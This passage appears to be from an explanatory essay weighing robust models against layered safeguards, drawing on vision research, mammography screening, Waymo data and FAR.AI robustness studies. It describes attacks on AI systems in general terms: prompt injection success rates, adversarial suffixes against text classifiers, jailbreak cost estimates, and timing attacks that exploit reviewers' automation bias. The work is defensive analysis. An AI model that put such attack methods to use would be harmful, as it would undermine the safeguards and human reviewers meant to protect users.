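The last row of the table shows why an operator should often use both a better model and more layers. Reducing the share of attacks that get past the model from 10% to 2% lowers the total from 2.5% to 0.5% if the other safeguards work as well as before. They may catch a smaller share, because the attacks that still get past the model are probably the hardest to stop. But even if the outer safeguards caught nothing, the total would be 2%, still below 2.5%.

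*Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives some evidence that protections can strengthen each other. It combined two protections in a language model by filtering dangerous material out of the training data and disrupting the model's internal activity on dangerous topics. Against some attacks, the combination worked better than filtering alone.

Halving any one of the formula's three factors halves the total, so an operator gets the most from whichever can be halved with the least expense and disruption. Disruption includes harmless pictures that the system blocks or mislabels. If three safeguards each wrongly block 1% of pictures, independently of one another, together they wrongly block almost 3%. Adversarial training makes models more robust, but they also make more mistakes on clean pictures.

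### What each reading of human vision implies

If people are robust to small changes in general, engineers know that robust perception is possible. That is a good reason for a public funder, or a laboratory that can wait ten years, to pay for research on robust models. It is much less useful to a company that has to secure a product this year, because human vision doesn't show that a robust machine is affordable. Bartoldson and co-workers estimate that matching people on CIFAR-10 with present methods would take about a billion times the computation of their best network.

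A generally robust model would also need other safeguards. A perfectly robust camera system would recognize a bag over a stop sign as a bag, but something else would still have to make the car slow down. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on their users' behalf, similarly concludes that systems with robust perception still need limits on planning and checks while they run.

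A less favorable reading is that people resist only attacks made for machines, and would fail against equally small changes computed with a good model of the brain. If so, engineers would have no example of robust perception, research on robust models would be riskier, and safeguards around the model would deserve more of the funding. A human reviewer would be an especially good safeguard, because an attack on the classifier would seldom fool the reviewer too.

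This inference has two weaknesses. People's failure wouldn't show that machines must fail, so it would justify hedging but not giving up on robust models. The human reviewer may also become less useful as the classifier improves. Gaziv and co-workers found that attacks on robust networks mislead people far more than attacks on standard ones do. As a hypothetical example, suppose attacks fool a standard classifier 10% of the time and the reviewer catches 90% of those pictures, so 1% get through. If attacks fool a robust classifier only 4% of the time, but the reviewer catches only half of those pictures because they also mislead people, 2% get through. A better model can therefore make the whole system worse if the next layer shares its remaining mistakes.

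If people are robust only when they have time, engineers should put money into systems that can take a second, slower look. The extra computation can be modest. The filter that checks 1,000 pictures a second needs 5 processors for a quick check or 500 for a slow one, but only 15 in all if it sends just the most doubtful 2% to the slow check. The weakness is that standard networks often assign high confidence to wrong answers, and an attacker who makes the quick check confidently wrong never faces the slow one. The evidence that time protects people is also thin.

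The remaining possibility is that people are robust only against the attackers found in nature, who get few tries, can't inspect a brain and may die if they fail. An operator can impose some of those conditions from outside the model by keeping its file secret, limiting queries and banning users who submit suspicious pictures. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers who hide malicious instructions in a language model's input succeed about half the time within ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would succeed 6.7% of the time, so limiting attackers to two tries would reduce their success rate to about 13%.

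Such limits work only where the operator controls access. Even there, an attacker can open many accounts, or practice on a surrogate model and use the allowed tries for attacks that already work on it. If anyone can download the model, the operator can't limit tries, so any protection must be in the model itself. This reading therefore favors outside safeguards for private services and robust models for public release. It may also be too pessimistic about human vision, since people resist many artificial changes that no natural attacker ever made.

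### How people protect their own perception

People already use defense in depth for their own senses when mistakes are serious. The balance organs of the inner ear respond to changes in rotation, so a pilot in cloud can't feel a long, steady turn and may believe the wings are level. Pilots train to trust their instruments over that feeling. A gyroscope makes a good second layer because it stays accurate during the motion that misleads the inner ear. Shoppers may also miss a counterfeit by eye, so central banks give banknotes raised print that people can feel, images that shift when someone tilts the note, and marks that only a machine can read.

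Breast cancer screening shows how much such a layer can add. In many European programs, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower et al., 2023) tested a computer program as a third reader for 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a scan, radiologists discussed it before deciding whether to call the woman back.

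| Readers whose flags count | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| The program alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the program | 261 |
| Two radiologists and the program | 269 |

Two radiologists and the program together found 19 more cancers than the two radiologists alone, an increase of almost 8%. One radiologist and the program also found slightly more than two radiologists did, which suggests that adding a different kind of reader can help more than adding a second reader of the same kind.

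The table also gives a rough test of whether the program and the radiologists missed cancers independently. The program found 246 cancers and the radiologists found 250. Together they found 269, so 227 were found by both, which is 92% of the program's total. If their misses were independent, the radiologists would also have found about 92% of all the cancers present. That would put the total at about 271, with about two missed by both.

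Among 55,000 women screened for breast cancer, doctors usually diagnose dozens more cancers before the next round of screening. Some of those tumors weren't there at the time of the scan, but others were barely visible. Having more readers examine the same X-ray can't recover what it doesn't show. For this reason, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations as well as partly independent models, so that a single corrupted sensor can't defeat them all.

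A person who only checks a machine's answers is probably a weaker layer than a radiologist who reads the scan independently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names two limits on human oversight: how fast people can decide, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, describe how an attacker could exploit that tendency. The attacker leaves the model alone until the reviewer trusts it and stops checking carefully, then attacks. In their simulations, a few well-timed attacks could do more harm than frequent ones, because frequent errors make the reviewer suspicious. The reviewers were also simulated, so the size of the effect on real people is unknown. Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found only nine that dealt seriously with human factors.

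### What driverless cars show

A driverless car is a layered system. It combines several kinds of sensors with maps and planning software, and the company and its regulators can take it off the road. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles through June 2026. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies roughly 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. Waymo also reports a 95% reduction in crashes that caused serious injury or death.

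These are the company's own figures, but an outside study supports the general result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organization, covered about 50 million driverless miles and counted 64 crashes that drivers would probably have had to report to the police.

In November 2026, Waymo nevertheless paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (*Fortune*, 2026) reports that several of its cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California then barred the cars from freeways. Waymo says nobody was hurt, and it kept running its cars on city streets.

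The pause doesn't contradict the crash figures. Construction closures are rare enough to have little effect on an average over 270 million miles. Waymo also drew its human benchmark from surface streets, so the 82% doesn't measure how the cars compare with people on freeways. But the incident does show that several cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same place.

More robust vision might not have helped. A car can enter a closure because it fails to see the barriers, or because it sees them and plans badly. In the second case, extra cameras and a perfect classifier would not help. A layer of defense outside the cars did work, since the regulator and the company could stop the freeway rides before anyone was injured.

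None of this measures resistance to deliberate attack, because attacks on driverless cars are rare or absent in ordinary traffic. If someone attacked a Waymo car once every 10 million miles and caused an injury crash every time, that would add 27 crashes to the 185, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall only from 82% to about 79%. A fleet could therefore be helpless against attackers and still have an excellent safety record. The human benchmark doesn't measure resistance to attack either, so we can't use these figures to rank people and cars on robustness.

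Laboratory attacks on classifiers also don't show whether layered defenses would fail. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that published attacks on machine learning systems often ignore real obstacles such as getting access, changing light and redundant sensors. An altered sign that fools a classifier in a photograph may not fool a car that approaches it with several sensors and a map. Finding out would require testing attacks on the whole car.

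### Where researchers would put the effort

The research nonprofit FAR.AI argued for fault tolerance in its 2023 paper *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. It said that a moderately well-funded attacker could probably exploit every machine learning system that does anything difficult. It also said that many people had worked on robustness with only modest progress, while few were working on systems that stay safe when a component fails.

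One of its main examples came from the board game Go. FAR.AI researchers and others had trained a program to attack KataGo, which plays far better than any human. The attacker took less than 14% as much computation to train as KataGo and won 97% of its games. A later version won 76% of the time even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. Greater skill evidently doesn't guarantee robustness, even in a game where programs are supposed to withstand an opponent who is trying to beat them. FAR.AI was also unsure about the human example, suggesting that people may have adversarial examples too, which are only harder to find.

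Layered defenses resemble ordinary computer security, where engineers limit what each program may do so that a break-in causes less damage. One proposal is to use several independent checks of different kinds, because one attack can often fool several similar models. Layered defenses and robust models can be combined. Even a system that gives its parts as little power as possible needs some core component that operators can trust, and a small component is easier to make trustworthy than a large one.

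In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), FAR.AI later trained language models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters to classify texts, for example to detect spam, and then attacked them. Making a model larger didn't reliably make it more robust, but adversarial training did. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to under 20%.

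Attackers benefited more from extra computation than defenders did. At every model size, when the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate with less than double the computation. But larger models shifted the balance toward the defender. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more computation than defending it. The defender also trains the model only once, while the attacker must spend computation on each text, so a defender who faces many attacks may be able to tolerate even an unfavorable ratio.

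A defender also has to guess what form an attack will take. Howe and colleagues trained models on attacks that added text at the end of a message. The larger models also resisted most attacks that inserted text near the end, but no model reliably resisted the same kind of text at the beginning. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared two kinds of attack on models of three sizes and likewise found that the benefit of size depends on the type of attack.

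In its most recent statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in layered defenses. It tested four leading language models and estimated what an attacker with little skill would have to spend to get dangerous help from each one reliably. For two models, the estimate was less than $300. FAR.AI found no reliable attack on the other two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated the cost at more than $14,000. The layered defenses include training the model to refuse as well as filters and monitors outside it, so the result doesn't show how well the filters and monitors would protect a model that wasn't trained to refuse.

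Dung and Mai favor research on techniques that fail in different circumstances from the existing ones, even if the new techniques fail more often. Such a technique has a low $c$ in the formula above, despite its high miss rate. They compared seven AI safety techniques with seven ways they can fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques have many of these failures in common. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate any of the correlations.

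*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models make more similar errors as they become more capable. An operator who adds a second and a third leading model as safeguards may therefore gain less protection each year. A fixed rule, a different sensor or a limit on what the system can do is less likely to share the model's mistakes.

The case for making models themselves robust is strongest where layered defenses are unavailable or too slow. Anyone who downloads a model can remove the filters around it, and a car approaching a junction can't wait for a human reviewer. The University of Edinburgh quotes Nicholas Carlini as warning that people won't be able to deploy machine learning as widely as they would like if it remains trivial to make models misbehave. For an online service that can delay an answer, limit its users and refer cases to a person, the evidence favors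 building independent layers first and adopting model improvements as they become available.

### Whether the argument extends to language models

Language models face attacks in words, and people are a much less promising example of robustness to those attacks. Hackenburg and colleagues (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. FAR.AI pointed out in 2023 that some cult members have lost their possessions, their freedom and even their lives through manipulation by other people. Human readers therefore don't prove that a system can understand arguments without ever being talked into anything harmful.

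Being persuaded isn't always a mistake, though. Someone who gives money to a good charity after talking with a machine may have changed their mind for good reasons. The correct label for a picture of bananas stays the same when the picture is perturbed, but the question of whether to donate often has no fixed right answer. Persuasion is more like an adversarial example when the right answer is clear, as when a fraudster talks someone into revealing a password.

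People may still be a good example of robustness to a narrower kind of attack. Howe and colleagues fooled text classifiers with programs that add a short, often nonsensical string of words or fragments. Someone who sees gibberish at the end of a spam email will presumably still recognize the email as spam. That would be like resisting a small perturbation to an image, but text has no equivalent of the L2 norm, and adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Howe and colleagues therefore had to make sure that their attacks didn't change the correct answers. The design guaranteed this for two tasks, and they checked a sample by hand for the others.

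Organizations limit what an employee can do alone rather than trying to hire people whom nobody can persuade. A bank, for example, requires two employees to approve a large transfer. A developer can similarly let a language model draft a payment but not send it. This restriction works no matter how persuasive the attacker is, as long as whoever approves the payment doesn't rely on the model's account of it.
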